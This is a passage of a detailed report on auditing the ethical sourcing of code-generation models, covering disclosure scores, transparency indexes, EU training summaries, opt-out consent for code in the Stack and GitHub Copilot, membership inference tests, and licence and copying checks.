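For a buyer interested in one model, the counts are more informative than the average. The mean emissions score is 1.35, but seven models scored 5 and the other 19 scored 0. The mean licensing score is higher, at 3.69, but 15 of the 26 models scored 3, which means that their documents specify something about licences that an outsider could not identify.

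A near-perfect transparency score of 5 is the score most likely to mislead. A developer can earn it with a single checkable statement about the inputs or the development process, so the scale can't distinguish a developer that published one useful link from one that published nearly everything.

IBM's Granite models have both of the top scores on working conditions, and both scores come from the third-party card for NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset. Granite also scored 5 on fair wages because the same card names the standards that NVIDIA's annotation firm uses to set pay, though it gives no amount. Third-party dataset cards lifted Granite from joint ninth place among the 26 models to joint second. IBM deserves some credit for choosing a well-documented dataset and linking to it, but the card doesn't cover the labour behind the rest of Granite.

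Practitioners' impressions match these results only loosely. In the taxonomy survey, 68.8% of respondents thought that no existing model was ethically sourced, while others named Llama, Qwen, StarCoder and OLMo 2 as at least partly ethically sourced. StarCoder's card had the highest mean score in the audit (2.70), but Qwen3-Coder's had the lowest (0.75) of the models that Xu and colleagues assessed on all 20 aspects.

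### OLMo's emissions

Searching beyond model cards can change the scores, as it does for the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI. None of the four OLMo cards in the audit contains anything about emissions, so an assessor who read only the cards would give every release a 0 and conclude that nothing had changed.

The technical reports give 69.78 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for OLMo 1 and about 154 tonnes for OLMo 2, so both releases score 5. The OLMo 3 report, which ES-Trace also uses for OLMo 3.1, has no emissions figure, so both of those releases score 0. Only someone who opened the reports would notice that the developers had stopped publishing the figure.

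The scores do not measure whether OLMo's emissions rose or fell. Reported emissions more than doubled from OLMo 1 to OLMo 2, while the score stayed at 5. Part of the increase presumably comes from a second model size, since the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 accounts for only about 52 of the 154 tonnes. OLMo 3's emissions may have been higher or lower than those of either earlier version.

There were similar surprises in other model families. Xu and colleagues looked for changes of three points or more between consecutive releases. Scores based on the model cards alone fell 14 times and rose seven times, which suggests that developers were becoming more secretive. When all the linked documents were included, scores fell seven times and rose 16 times. Two of those rises were errors, but excluding them still leaves twice as many rises as falls.

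Large score changes were also more closely related to how much a card had been rewritten than to how much time had passed. Pairs of cards with more similar wording differed less in score (a correlation of −0.45), while the number of releases between them was only weakly correlated with the difference (0.15). Before accusing a developer of withdrawing information, an assessor should check whether someone simply rewrote the card.

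### Evidence about the wrong model

Following links also introduces mistakes, because a linked document may describe a different model or method. The 15-billion-parameter StarCoder2, for example, scored 5 on emissions because of the figures for the two smaller models. The GitHub links for Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeQwen1.5 now lead to renamed repositories about Qwen3. DeepSeek-Coder-V2's metadata links to a paper about an earlier method instead of the model's own report, which accounts for both false rises.

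The licensing evidence for StarCoder contains a subtler error. Its publisher, the BigCode project, describes both generations of the model on one organisation card. According to the card, StarCoder was trained on the original, permissively licensed Stack, and StarCoder2 on a second version that also includes code with no licence. Gemma cited the passage about the second version as evidence for the first StarCoder. The score might have been the same either way, but anyone who relied on the quotation would be misinformed about StarCoder's training data.

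The search can also stop just short of relevant evidence. OLMo 1 scored 5 on informed consent because its model card links to the dataset used in its main training run. The later OLMo models scored 0 because their cards link only to the smaller datasets used in subsequent rounds of training. Their main training data is documented, but only with the base models they were built from. The audit included five models with this problem. For four of them, one to three further steps led to a description of the original data. The fifth, a Granite model, is listed as its own base model.

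ES-Trace sometimes misses text that was available to it. To keep the prompts short, it gives Gemma only the paragraphs of a technical paper that contain keywords for the aspect, the paragraphs that follow them, and any tables. A paper that discusses "remuneration" could lose points if the keyword list has only "wages" and "pay". ES-Trace also missed the entire technical report for CodeGemma, a Google model, which may partly explain why CodeGemma dropped from second to fifth among the ten families as the search widened.

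These errors barely affect the overall averages. When Xu and colleagues removed the evidence that belonged to other sizes of the same release, the L2 mean fell from 2.71 to 2.70. That's reassuring for a study of 26 models, but someone assessing a single model may be relying on its only score for an aspect, and that score may be wrong. Shared documents also spread mistakes across models. Of the 158 scores that rose between L0 and L2, 64 depended on eight documents shared by several models.

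For each piece of evidence, the assessor should note which model, size and release it describes, and keep a dated copy. Xu and colleagues fetched their documents on 27 August 2026 and recorded a digital fingerprint of each, so that others can tell whether a file has changed.

### How far to trust the scores

Two of the researchers scored a sample of 230 pairs of document and aspect without seeing Gemma's answers. They measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

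weighted kappa = 1 − D / E

Here D is the average squared difference between the two raters' scores, and E is the average squared difference expected if their scores were paired at random. A gap of four points therefore counts 16 times as much as a gap of one. Gemma's weighted kappa with the human raters was 0.83, which is high.

Gemma and a person gave exactly the same score 76% of the time, and most of their disagreements were small. Taking the highest score across documents probably adds to the error, because an overgenerous score for one document becomes the final score unless another document scores higher. A one-point difference between two models on a single aspect is therefore weak grounds for preferring either.

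Eighty of the pairs had scores from both researchers. On these, the researchers agreed with each other somewhat better (a kappa of 0.87) than Gemma agreed with them (0.80). The difference was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval ran from Gemma being 0.19 worse to 0.02 better, so a sample of 80 can't rule out a real gap. Rescoring the sample gave the same results every time Gemma returned an answer, which shows that the method is repeatable but not that its scores are correct.

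The human raters used the same five questions as Gemma, so their agreement does not validate the questions. Zhuolin Xu and Shin Hwei Tan worked on both the taxonomy and the audit, so the audit isn't an independent test of the taxonomy. Gemma, which is a Google model, also rated the documents of two Google models, and the sample contained too few pairs from their cards to show whether it favoured them.

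The choice of models matters more. All 26 are official releases that anyone can download from Hugging Face, and their publishers probably document them better than most publishers do. The audit does not cover the closed models behind many of the most popular coding agents.

Above all, the scores rate disclosure and not conduct, so even a precise, verifiable and miserable hourly wage could earn a 5.

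### Who can get the model, and who should

In the taxonomy, accountability means that outsiders can trace how a model was developed and who is responsible for it. Access is a separate dimension that covers both the availability of the model and its materials and proper control over them.

The main argument for openness is that it allows scrutiny. Xu and colleagues cite StarCoder's developers, who object that closed models prevent public oversight, make safety harder to assess and limit contributions from the wider community. A researcher can test the same version of an open-weight model for years, while a company that runs a closed service can change or withdraw the model, or refuse access to a critic.

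However, open weights don't guarantee access. Kimi K2.7 Code scored 5 for accessibility, but it has a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it needs about a terabyte of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. A 7-billion-parameter model at the same precision needs about seven gigabytes and would run on many laptops. For a student without expensive hardware, a cheap closed service may be more accessible than Kimi K2.7 Code.

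The taxonomy also counts prohibitive prices and regional restrictions as problems of access, which an assessor can measure directly. The countries where a developer sells its service are usually public. Dividing the price of a fixed set of programming tasks by a typical programmer's daily pay in each country would show how affordable the tool is there. For open weights, the equivalent is the cost of hardware that runs the model at a usable speed. ES-Trace measures none of this, because it rates only what the documents disclose.

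Developers have good reasons to restrict some access. Xu and colleagues point to personal information in the training data, and the risk of misuse is a reason to keep the weights closed. A developer would therefore lose points on a simple openness score for protecting people.

An assessor can ask what the developer withholds, why, and who outside the company can still inspect it. For instance, a developer might keep the training data private but let an independent auditor search it. This protects people whose information is in the data and still lets the auditor check the developer's claims.

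### Closed models and the Transparency Index

For closed models, the nearest counterpart to ES-Trace is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly rating of companies by researchers at Stanford and other universities. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), rated 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, of which 34 concern what goes into a model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use. Several indicators closely match aspects of the taxonomy, such as the pay and location of data workers, carbon emissions, and whether users learn that their data will go into training.

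The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's three editions, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, Meta and two Chinese developers formed a middle group that averaged 36. Training data and computing power were among the most opaque subjects. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used, an overlap known as contamination in the testing sense.

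The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the fall does not by itself show that companies became far more secretive, because the researchers also changed the questions. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team's own summary, explains that the new edition set stricter criteria for several indicators and added four companies, two of which scored lowest. The share of approached companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, and companies that write their own reports tend to score higher.

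Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. It still finished among the top three.

A company can release its model weights and still score low on transparency. The five companies with open weights scored higher on average than the eight without, but much of that lead comes from IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged 81. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30. DeepSeek scored 32 on the Index, yet all three of its models in the ES-Trace audit scored 5 for transparency. The two studies rated different DeepSeek models, but the contrast is probably due mainly to their methods. ES-Trace bases each score on the best piece of evidence for a broad aspect, while the Index counts how many separate questions a company has answered.

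Xu and colleagues compared their ranking of six developers with the 2024 Index and found that the two agreed more closely when they read more documents. The rank correlation rose from 0.26 with cards alone to 0.66 with the widest set of documents. This is encouraging, but with only six developers, a correlation of 0.66 could easily arise by chance.

A buyer should also check which model was scored. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Claude 4 for Anthropic, o3 for OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 for Google. All three models have since had successors, so the 2025 score is evidence of a company's disclosure habits but doesn't assess the model now on sale.

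### The European summary of training content

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who provides a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) supplies the form, which the Commission calls a "common minimal baseline". The form covers public and private datasets, scraped websites, users' data and synthetic data, as well as how the provider dealt with limits on data mining and with illegal content. It has no section on wages or energy.

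The duty to publish a summary of training content has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, looked for summaries in January 2026 and found four, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

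They scored each of the five documents on 242 points, marking each point 0, 0.5 or 1 and giving more weight to the important questions. Each document received one grade for transparency and another for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights. The document for Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland, received an A and an A+. Phi-4's received a D and an F. Its answer to a question about public data was that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". That sentence would probably score 1 on the ES-Trace scale.

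One evaluator scored each document and the other then verified the marks. They recorded no disagreements, but this is weaker support for the scores than agreement between raters who work separately, as the ES-Trace raters did on their shared sample.

Many more summaries appeared before the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, the AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group to which Blankvoort and Pandit belong, found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawls, although the template asks for them. Some, including Mistral, had not identified their crawlers either. A programmer who keeps code on a personal website therefore can't tell from these summaries whether a company copied it.

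The AI Accountability Lab keeps a running list of grades called *GPAI Training Transparency*. The Lab gave DeepSeek-V4 a D+ for both transparency and usefulness. Anthropic's published summary for Claude Opus 5.5 is one of 16 that the Lab has not yet graded.

According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, and can restrict a model's access to the market. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff shortly before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

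Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, and describes a change from the previous year's cooperative approach. The requests covered copyright as well as safety and cybersecurity, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, but the commissioner in charge did not say which companies had received them. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A small staff has to divide its attention between such matters and training summaries.

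Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that the European rules and a similar Californian law reveal what a dataset contains but not the practices, standards and reasons behind it. Even a complete summary might name a public collection of code, for example, without explaining why the developer thought it acceptable to use or how it responded when an author objected.

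A firm considering a closed coding agent should still look for the summary and check that it covers the exact model on offer. If the law required a summary and the firm can't find one, it should record that in its assessment as a finding about the provider. It can then ask for the list of crawled websites in its written questions to the seller. If the firm builds its own product on the model, it can also report to the AI Office through the channel the office has opened for such companies.

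## Checking whether authors agreed to the use of their code

Programmers can learn from a summary of training content that a company collected public code from GitHub, but not whether the people who wrote that code agreed. Under the ES-CodeGen taxonomy, consent counts as informed only if authors know how the model's makers will use their code and agree before that happens. An assessor therefore has to find out what the makers told authors and what the makers treated as agreement.

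### No notice, opt-out, opt-in and refusal by licence

A model developer can collect public code without telling anyone. For Codex, OpenAI took 179 gigabytes of Python from 54 million public GitHub repositories and published neither the data nor any information about its licences, as Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) note in *The Stack*. Defenders argue that exceptions to copyright, such as fair use in the United States, probably cover training. Opponents reply that a model is a derivative work of its training code and is subject to that code's licences. Kocetkov and colleagues separate the legal question from the ethical one, since authors might deserve a say even where the law doesn't give them one. Authors who don't know about the training can't object to it, so a lack of objections doesn't show that they agreed.

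Under an opt-out scheme, the maker announces the use and removes the code of anyone who objects. This takes little work and keeps nearly all the data. Hughes, de Vries and colleagues (2023), in *The BigCode Project Governance Card*, place the Stack's opt-out scheme "between implicit and explicit consent". They reason that an open-source licence usually signals that authors are willing to have their work reused. But many authors chose their licences before models could write useful code, so they should also have a chance to withdraw.

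Under an opt-in system, code is left out unless its author agrees to its use. The argument for opt-in is that each agreement leaves a record that an assessor can check. Xu and colleagues call individual consent impractical for datasets gathered from the web. The Stack's makers downloaded 137 million repositories. If requests for consent had the same 3.3% response rate as Xu and colleagues' earlier survey invitations, and half of those who answered agreed, about 2.3 million of those repositories would remain.

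Training on less code can make a model less capable. Kocetkov and colleagues trained small models on Python code, with near-duplicates removed, and gave them 100 attempts at each problem in HumanEval, a set of 164 programming exercises. A model trained on code under any licence or none solved 44% of the problems, and one trained only on permissively licensed code solved 37%. The second model still did as well as a Codex model of similar size. These models had 350 million parameters, so the gap may be different for current models. An opt-in dataset, though, would presumably be much smaller than a permissively licensed one.

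Some developers who withdrew their code from the Stack said that an opt-out scheme might still be illegal and morally wrong. One survey respondent wanted opt-in consent even for code under the MIT licence if its author had released it "before the proliferation of LLMs". These objections have merit, because an author's silence isn't agreement, even when a model's maker didn't ask because asking was difficult. The difficulty also depends on who is asking. Researchers who copy repositories in bulk have no easy way to reach the authors, whereas GitHub can ask every user who logs in.

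Authors can also refuse in advance by adding a clause to their licence that forbids AI training. The clause need only be one sentence, and anyone who copies the code with its licence passes the refusal on. However, if fair use covers training, the model's maker doesn't need the author's permission and the clause may have no legal effect. Such a licence also fails the usual definition of open source, which doesn't allow an author to exclude particular uses, so some projects will avoid the code.

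Makers sort licences with software, which may not recognise a clause that a programmer has written to forbid training. The second version of the Stack includes files in which the software found no licence, so it could include code with a refusal that the software missed. According to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), people who upload code also grant GitHub a separate licence, which covers improving AI models. A programmer could therefore forbid everyone else to train on a public repository but still have given GitHub permission. An assessor with access to the training data can search it for phrases such as "may not be used to train" and count the files that the maker kept despite a refusal.

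### How the Stack handled objections

The Stack, a dataset of code repositories, has the best-documented opt-out scheme for code. BigCode, an open research collaboration led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, downloaded the repositories between November 2021 and June 2022. It released the dataset on 27 October 2022 and introduced a search tool called "Am I in The Stack" on 15 November. Developers can enter a GitHub username to see which of that user's repositories, if any, are in the dataset.

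At first, people who wanted their code removed filled in a form with their username and email address. BigCode then invited them to a private repository, where they posted a removal request from their own account, and someone checked it by hand. Later, the tool produced a link that let them send the request through GitHub in two clicks. Software accepted the request if the sender's username matched the repository owner's. BigCode keeps a record of accepted requests so that it can leave the same repositories out of future versions.

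Matching usernames is an easy way to stop strangers from removing other people's work. But it lets only the repository's owner decide, and the owner may have written little of the code. Someone who has contributed hundreds of changes to another person's project can't withdraw them this way.

*SantaCoder* (Ben Allal, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports the first round of removal requests. Nine people, with 299 repositories between them, asked for removal before the cut-off on 31 October 2022. Of these repositories, 161 were not in the dataset because they lacked a permissive licence, and BigCode removed the other 138 from the next version. Each request covered all of a person's public repositories, so the figure of 299 doesn't measure how many projects they were worried about.

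By the time BigCode prepared the data for StarCoder in 2023, 44 people had opted out of having their code included. Before training StarCoder2, BigCode announced the training run on X, added the new repositories to the tool that lets developers search for their code, and accepted opt-out requests until 20 November 2023. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) report that it then removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations. This removed 22,066 files, about 0.003% of some 654 million. A scan for malicious software had removed more than twice as many files.

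The removals covered code, pull requests and issues (discussions of bugs and proposals), but not the documentation or Stack Overflow posts in the same training data. The choice of code for the second version also weakened the argument from licences. Lozhkov and colleagues left out copyleft code, partly because they were unsure how its authors felt about training, but included code with no licence, whose authors had given no sign that they wanted anyone to reuse it.

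BigCode asked the first people who opted out why they did so. Some preferred an opt-in system, and some thought it unfair to use their code without paying them. Others feared legal liability if someone traced a model's output back to their work. Still others thought their code was too poor to train on, or had left personal details in it. Hughes and colleagues don't say how common each reason was. The last two are not really objections to AI training. Someone worried about an exposed email address, for example, might be content if BigCode removed only the address.

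The scheme's main weakness is that removing a project leaves any copies of it in place. Open-source licences let anyone copy a project into their own repository, and copying is extremely common on GitHub. The repositories that BigCode downloaded contained 51.76 billion files, of which only 5.28 billion were unique, so each unique file appeared almost ten times on average. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that it needs more work.

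An assessor can measure how much withdrawn code remains by sampling files from withdrawn repositories and searching the latest version of the dataset for identical or nearly identical ones. BigCode already had software for finding near-duplicates, which it used to avoid training on the same code repeatedly. Deciding what to do with the copies is harder, because the person who made a copy under a permissive licence had the right to do so, may have improved it, and may be happy for a model to learn from it.

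BigCode also can't directly control copies of the dataset that people downloaded earlier. People had downloaded the Stack 50,200 times by May 2023. Its terms require them to switch to the latest usable version, but an author can't see whether they have. Removing code from the dataset also doesn't change a model that has already learned from it.

### Why few people opt out

Ninety-one requests looks like overwhelming approval from everyone else. But the opt-out rate is the product of three numbers:

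opt-out rate = share of authors who hear of the scheme × share of those who object × share of objectors who complete a request

Suppose a dataset contains code by a million authors and its maker receives 100 requests. Very different situations could produce that total:

| Authors who hear of the scheme | Share of them who object | Share of objectors who complete a request | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
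| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 100% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 50% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 50% | 100 |

The maker receives 100 requests in both rows. In the top row, almost all authors know about the scheme and are content. In the bottom row, hardly any authors know about it, but one in five of the informed authors objects.

Few authors likely knew they could opt out of the Stack. The first round of opt-outs closed four days after the dataset was released and two weeks before BigCode introduced the search tool. The announcement on X probably reached people who follow AI research more than the average programmer with an old project on GitHub.

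The best evidence that informed authors don't mind their code being used comes from interviews and workshops that BigCode's members held in early 2023 with 50 people, including research scientists and software engineers. Most were neutral or positive about training on their permissively licensed work. They all liked the search tool, and none of those interviewed wanted to opt out. But BigCode found them through the Alan Turing Institute, a related project on open research, and events about open data and the internet, where enthusiasm for sharing is likely to be high.

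Fifty people is also a small sample. If 6% of all authors objected, a random sample of 50 would contain no objectors about 5% of the time (0.94 to the power of 50). Among a million authors, that 6% would be 60,000 people, far more than 100.

A model's maker could learn more than the raw opt-out rate shows by writing to 1,000 authors chosen at random and counting how many withdraw their code. If 50 do, while only one in 10,000 withdraws without a letter, then most of the apparent approval came from authors who didn't know their code was used. The maker of a search tool could also report how many people found their own code and left it there, since those people knew about the use, though they are not typical authors. If a maker reports only the raw opt-out rate, the assessor should record the authors' wishes as unknown.

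### GitHub's change to Copilot in April 2026

GitHub could easily have asked Copilot users before training on their data, but it chose an opt-out. According to Classmethod's *I checked the settings*, a Copilot user's account of the change, GitHub had previously stated that it did not train on data from any plan. Since 24 April 2026 it has trained on data from Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ unless users switch this off in their settings. Brethof AI's *GitHub Copilot in VS Code review* also lists the Max plan.

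The data includes prompts, suggestions, surrounding code, comments, file names, the repository's structure and how the user navigates it. GitHub may share this data with affiliated companies, including Microsoft, but not with outside model developers for their own training. It kept the settings of users who had already opted out of data collection for product improvement.

GitHub gives three reasons for training on data from Copilot's users. It says that training on Microsoft employees' use of Copilot led to "meaningful improvements", with programmers accepting more suggestions in several languages, that data from a wider range of people should help further, and that other companies also train on user data. The announcement gives no figures for the improvement, and what other companies do has no bearing on whether Copilot's users agree.

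*GitHub to use Copilot interaction data for training by default* (Sawers, 2026) collects reactions from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. One user called the default a "dark pattern", a design that steers people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, and thought nobody would opt in if asked. If that's true, it counts heavily against the default, because a company that expects people to refuse can't reasonably treat their silence as agreement. Another user had moved all their software to a private server and planned to release no more open-source code.

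A third asked how the change could be legal in the EU, where consent to the use of personal data has to be freely given, specific and informed. For users in the European Economic Area and the UK, GitHub instead cites "legitimate interest", which allows a company to use personal data without consent unless people's rights outweigh its reasons. Users can object. Whether or not this satisfies the law, an assessor shouldn't record it as consent, since GitHub has chosen a legal basis that doesn't require any.

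Switching the setting off stops only future collection. Users can ask GitHub to delete personal data it already holds, but removing particular information from a trained model was still an unsolved problem when Hughes and colleagues wrote about it.

The setting also belongs to the person using Copilot, who may not have written the code. Suppose six people with personal plans share a private repository, and five switch training off. When the sixth uses Copilot on the project, it can still collect code that the other five wrote. GitHub excludes repositories owned by its enterprise customers, but a small team or volunteer project may not have this protection. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* prohibits staff from using personal plans on the university's code unless they have switched training off and obtained written approval. An assessor of any shared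 project should check the plan and settings of everyone who works on it.

### Testing a model for an author's code

Authors can look themselves up in the Stack because BigCode published it. If a model's maker keeps its training data private, they can try membership inference, a statistical test of whether a particular file was in that data. It works because a model usually predicts code from its training data better than other code.

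The test starts with perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts a file. The model reads the file as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability P to each one based on those before it. For a file of t tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/t) × the sum of log P over all t tokens)

A perplexity of 2 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Low perplexity alone proves little, because some code is easy for any model to predict. Ma and colleagues therefore compared the target model with a reference model trained on other data:

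L = log(target model's perplexity / reference model's perplexity)

A clearly negative L suggests that the file was in the target's training data. Suppose the target has a perplexity of 2 on an unusual file and the reference has 4. L is then log(2/4), or about −0.69, which is clearly negative. On a standard piece of setup code, the perplexities might be 1.5 and 1.6. The target predicts this file even better, but L is only about −0.06 because the reference also predicts it well.

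Ma and colleagues reported their results as AUC, the chance, as a percentage, that the test ranks a random training file above a random file from outside the training data. Guessing would score 50. Perplexity alone scored 55.9–69.1 across three models and two sets of programming problems. With a reference model that specialised in code, the scores rose to 76.2–86.8.

Even the best of these scores produces many errors. If L followed bell curves of equal width for training files and other files, a test with an AUC of 86.8 would catch about 47% of training files while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. Suppose 10% of files like an author's were in the training data. Among 1,000 such files, the test would correctly flag about 47 of the 100 training files and wrongly flag 45 of the other 900, so a positive result would be right only about half the time.

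In practice the test may do worse. Ma and colleagues didn't have the models' original training data, so they trained the models further on a few hundred or a few thousand known problems and tried to detect those. A model probably retains clearer traces of a small, recent set than of one file among hundreds of millions. The test also needs the model's probabilities, so it can't be used on many commercial services. Newer methods rely on other signals. *Effective Code Membership Inference for Code Completion Models via Adversarial Prompts* (2025), for example, uses adversarial prompts. An author using any of these methods should measure its error rate on the model being tested, rather than take the rate from a paper about another model.

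Testing whether a model learned from an author's files requires comparable files that the model can't have seen, such as the author's unpublished code from the same period. Newer code makes a poor comparison because it may use libraries released after the model's training, and the model would then predict it badly whether or not it had learned from the older files.

Testing many files gives stronger evidence than testing one. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, about ten of 200 files should test positive by chance. Sixty positives would be hard to dismiss as false alarms, although errors may cluster because one person's files resemble each other.

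*Analyzing Code Provenance in LLMs for Programming Education* (2026), which applies the test to coding assignments, treats a positive result as a sign that the model has "seen" or memorised the code. That reading is too strong for a complaint about consent, because the result may be a false alarm or the model may have learned from someone else's copy of the file. The average file on GitHub has almost ten copies, so the second possibility is serious. A positive result therefore doesn't show that the maker took the code from the author's own repository, that it ignored a request to leave the code out, or that the author had refused.

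A negative result from membership inference is also weak evidence. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) describes differential privacy, a defence that limits how much a model can learn from any single training example. This protects private code from people who use membership inference to spy on it, but also makes it harder for authors to detect that a model's maker used their work.

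Authors can get firmer evidence by marking their code before they publish it. An author could write 1,000 odd but readable sentences of the same kind, choose one at random, put it in the comments of many files and keep the other 999 private. The author can later test whether a model predicts the published sentence more easily than all the others. A model that wasn't trained on that sentence would have a one in 1,000 chance of doing so. The author doesn't need a reference model or a guess about how well the model predicts unfamiliar code.

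The sentence used as a mark should be readable, because cleaning software may remove a random string of characters. BigCode's software, for example, searched for random-looking strings to mask secret access keys. A mark that appears only once may leave no trace in the model. Marking also can't help with code that a model's maker has already collected. An author who publishes the same project in two places can give each version its own mark, which may show where the maker's copy came from.

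## Checking licences, credit and copied output

Authors who never opt out of a dataset may still have set conditions on their code through its licence. The ES-CodeGen taxonomy covers these conditions under "licensing", credit under "source acknowledgement" and copied output under "generation distinctiveness".

### How software detects licences, and how it fails

Nobody can check the licences of 137 million repositories by hand, so dataset makers use software. For the first version of the Stack, Kocetkov and colleagues started with the licences that owners had selected on GitHub, which covered 26.4 million repositories. On the other 110.9 million, they ran a program that finds licence files and predicts which licence each contains, with a confidence score. They treated a repository as permissive only if the top prediction for every such file was a permissive licence.

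The team found no licence for about 82% of repositories. Copyright normally reserves the rights to the author unless the author gives permission, so the team left this code out.

Software can also identify a licence correctly and still admit the code by mistake, if its users have put that licence on the wrong list. Kocetkov and colleagues listed the Mozilla, GNU Lesser and Eclipse licences (MPL, LGPL and EPL) as permissive, but all three are weak copyleft licences, whose terms apply to changed versions of the licensed part but not to the rest of a program. Someone pointed out the mistake after the team had finished its experiments. The team then removed the affected files, which made up less than 0.5% of the Python data, and adopted a list of permissive licences from an outside group, the Blue Oak Council. An assessor could have caught this error in a few minutes by reading the list of accepted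 licences, without seeing any of the data.

A single licence label for a whole repository is often too crude, because projects contain code borrowed from other projects. For the second version of the Stack, Lozhkov and colleagues had a repository-level licence for only about 3% of repositories. In the rest, they searched for files with names such as LICENSE or README, ran the ScanCode licence detector on them, and applied each result to the files under the same folder. This works well when a borrowed library has its own folder and licence file. It would probably miss the licence of a borrowed file if the only notice is a comment at the top of that file.

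The second version also kept files with no detected licence, so if the software missed a copyleft licence, the code entered the dataset as "unlicensed". The first version would have left that code out. An assessor should therefore ask what a maker does with code when the detector finds no licence, as well as how accurate the detector is.

The first Stack included a file if at least one repository containing it had a permissive licence. This rule keeps permissive code that someone has copied into a copyleft project, but it also lets in a copyleft file if just one person wrongly releases a copy under a permissive licence. If a copyleft file has nine copies in other people's repositories, and each copier has a 2% chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* lists duplicates under different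 licences as an open research problem, and notes that detectors also wrongly exclude code that was fine to use.

An assessor with access to the data can estimate the error rate by reading a random sample. If eight of 400 files labelled permissive turn out not to be, the rate is 2%, and the true figure probably lies between 1% and 4%. The first Stack had about 317 million permissive files in its 30 languages, so a 2% error rate would mean more than six million mislabelled files. Counting the files that appear under conflicting licences in different repositories also helps, because it shows how many labels are in doubt, though someone still has to work out which label is right.

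### Why permissive code still needs credit

Filtering out copyleft code does not remove the duty to give credit. The MIT licence requires any copy or substantial portion of the code to include the copyright notice and the licence text. The Apache licence also requires a note of any changes. A few licences, such as the Unlicense and CC0, require no credit, but Kocetkov and colleagues found these two in only about 0.5% of repositories, compared with 9.6% for MIT.

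A model's output normally comes without a licence or copyright notice. The notice usually appears once, in a separate file or at the top of a long one, often far from the function the model is completing. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) found that code models had memorised licence texts, documentation and some unique pieces of code. They probably memorised the licence texts because so many repositories include them. But a model that can reproduce the MIT licence may still be unable to identify who should be credited for a particular function.

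A licence requires credit only when someone copies the code or builds on it. If a model has seen thousands of sorting functions and writes another, its maker doesn't owe any single author a notice. The taxonomy's aspect is broader than this legal duty because the people who wrote those functions did contribute something. A maker can acknowledge them collectively by publishing a list of sources. BigCode did this for StarCoder2 by releasing a permanent identifier for each source file, so outsiders can look up exactly which files were in the training data.

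A list of hundreds of millions of files provides real transparency but gives authors fairly little credit, because nobody who uses the sorting function will read it. An assessor should record separately whether a list of sources exists and how often the tool names the right author and licence when it reproduces somebody's code.

### How to measure copying

Before counting copies, an assessor has to decide what a copy is. Here is a short function, followed by two that a model might produce:

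```
def total(prices, rate):
    subtotal = sum(prices)
    return subtotal * (1 + rate)

def total(items, tax):
    s = sum(items)
    return s * (1 + tax)

def total(items, tax):
    result = 0
    for p in items:
        result += p * (1 + tax)
    return result
```

Exact match is the strictest test for copying, and under it both of the later functions count as original. Token overlap allows for some differences. The first function has 22 tokens if names, numbers and punctuation marks each count as one. The second differs in six of them, all names, so 16 of the 22 match, or 73%. The second function therefore counts as a copy at a threshold of 70% but not at 75%.

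Clone detection, which engineers developed to find duplicated code in large projects, compares structure as well as text. Researchers usually distinguish four types. A Type I clone differs from the original only in spacing and comments. A Type II clone can also differ in its names, and a Type III clone in some of its statements. A Type IV clone does the same job with different code. The second function is a Type II clone of the first, and a detector that ignores names would score it at 100%. The third is a Type IV clone because it gives the same answers apart from tiny rounding differences. A text comparison would probably miss it.

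None of this establishes that a model copied anything, because any competent programmer might write these three lines. A fair test needs to know how often similar code would turn up anyway. Suppose an assessor asks a model to complete 1,000 functions from its training data, and gives the same task to a similar model that never saw them. The results might look like this:

| Similarity needed to count as a copy | Model that saw the functions | Model that didn't | Difference |
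|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 4 (0.4%) | 1 | 3 |
| 90% | 12 (1.2%) | 4 | 8 |
| 75% | 31 (3.1%) | 22 | 9 |
| 50% | 90 (9.0%) | 84 | 6 |

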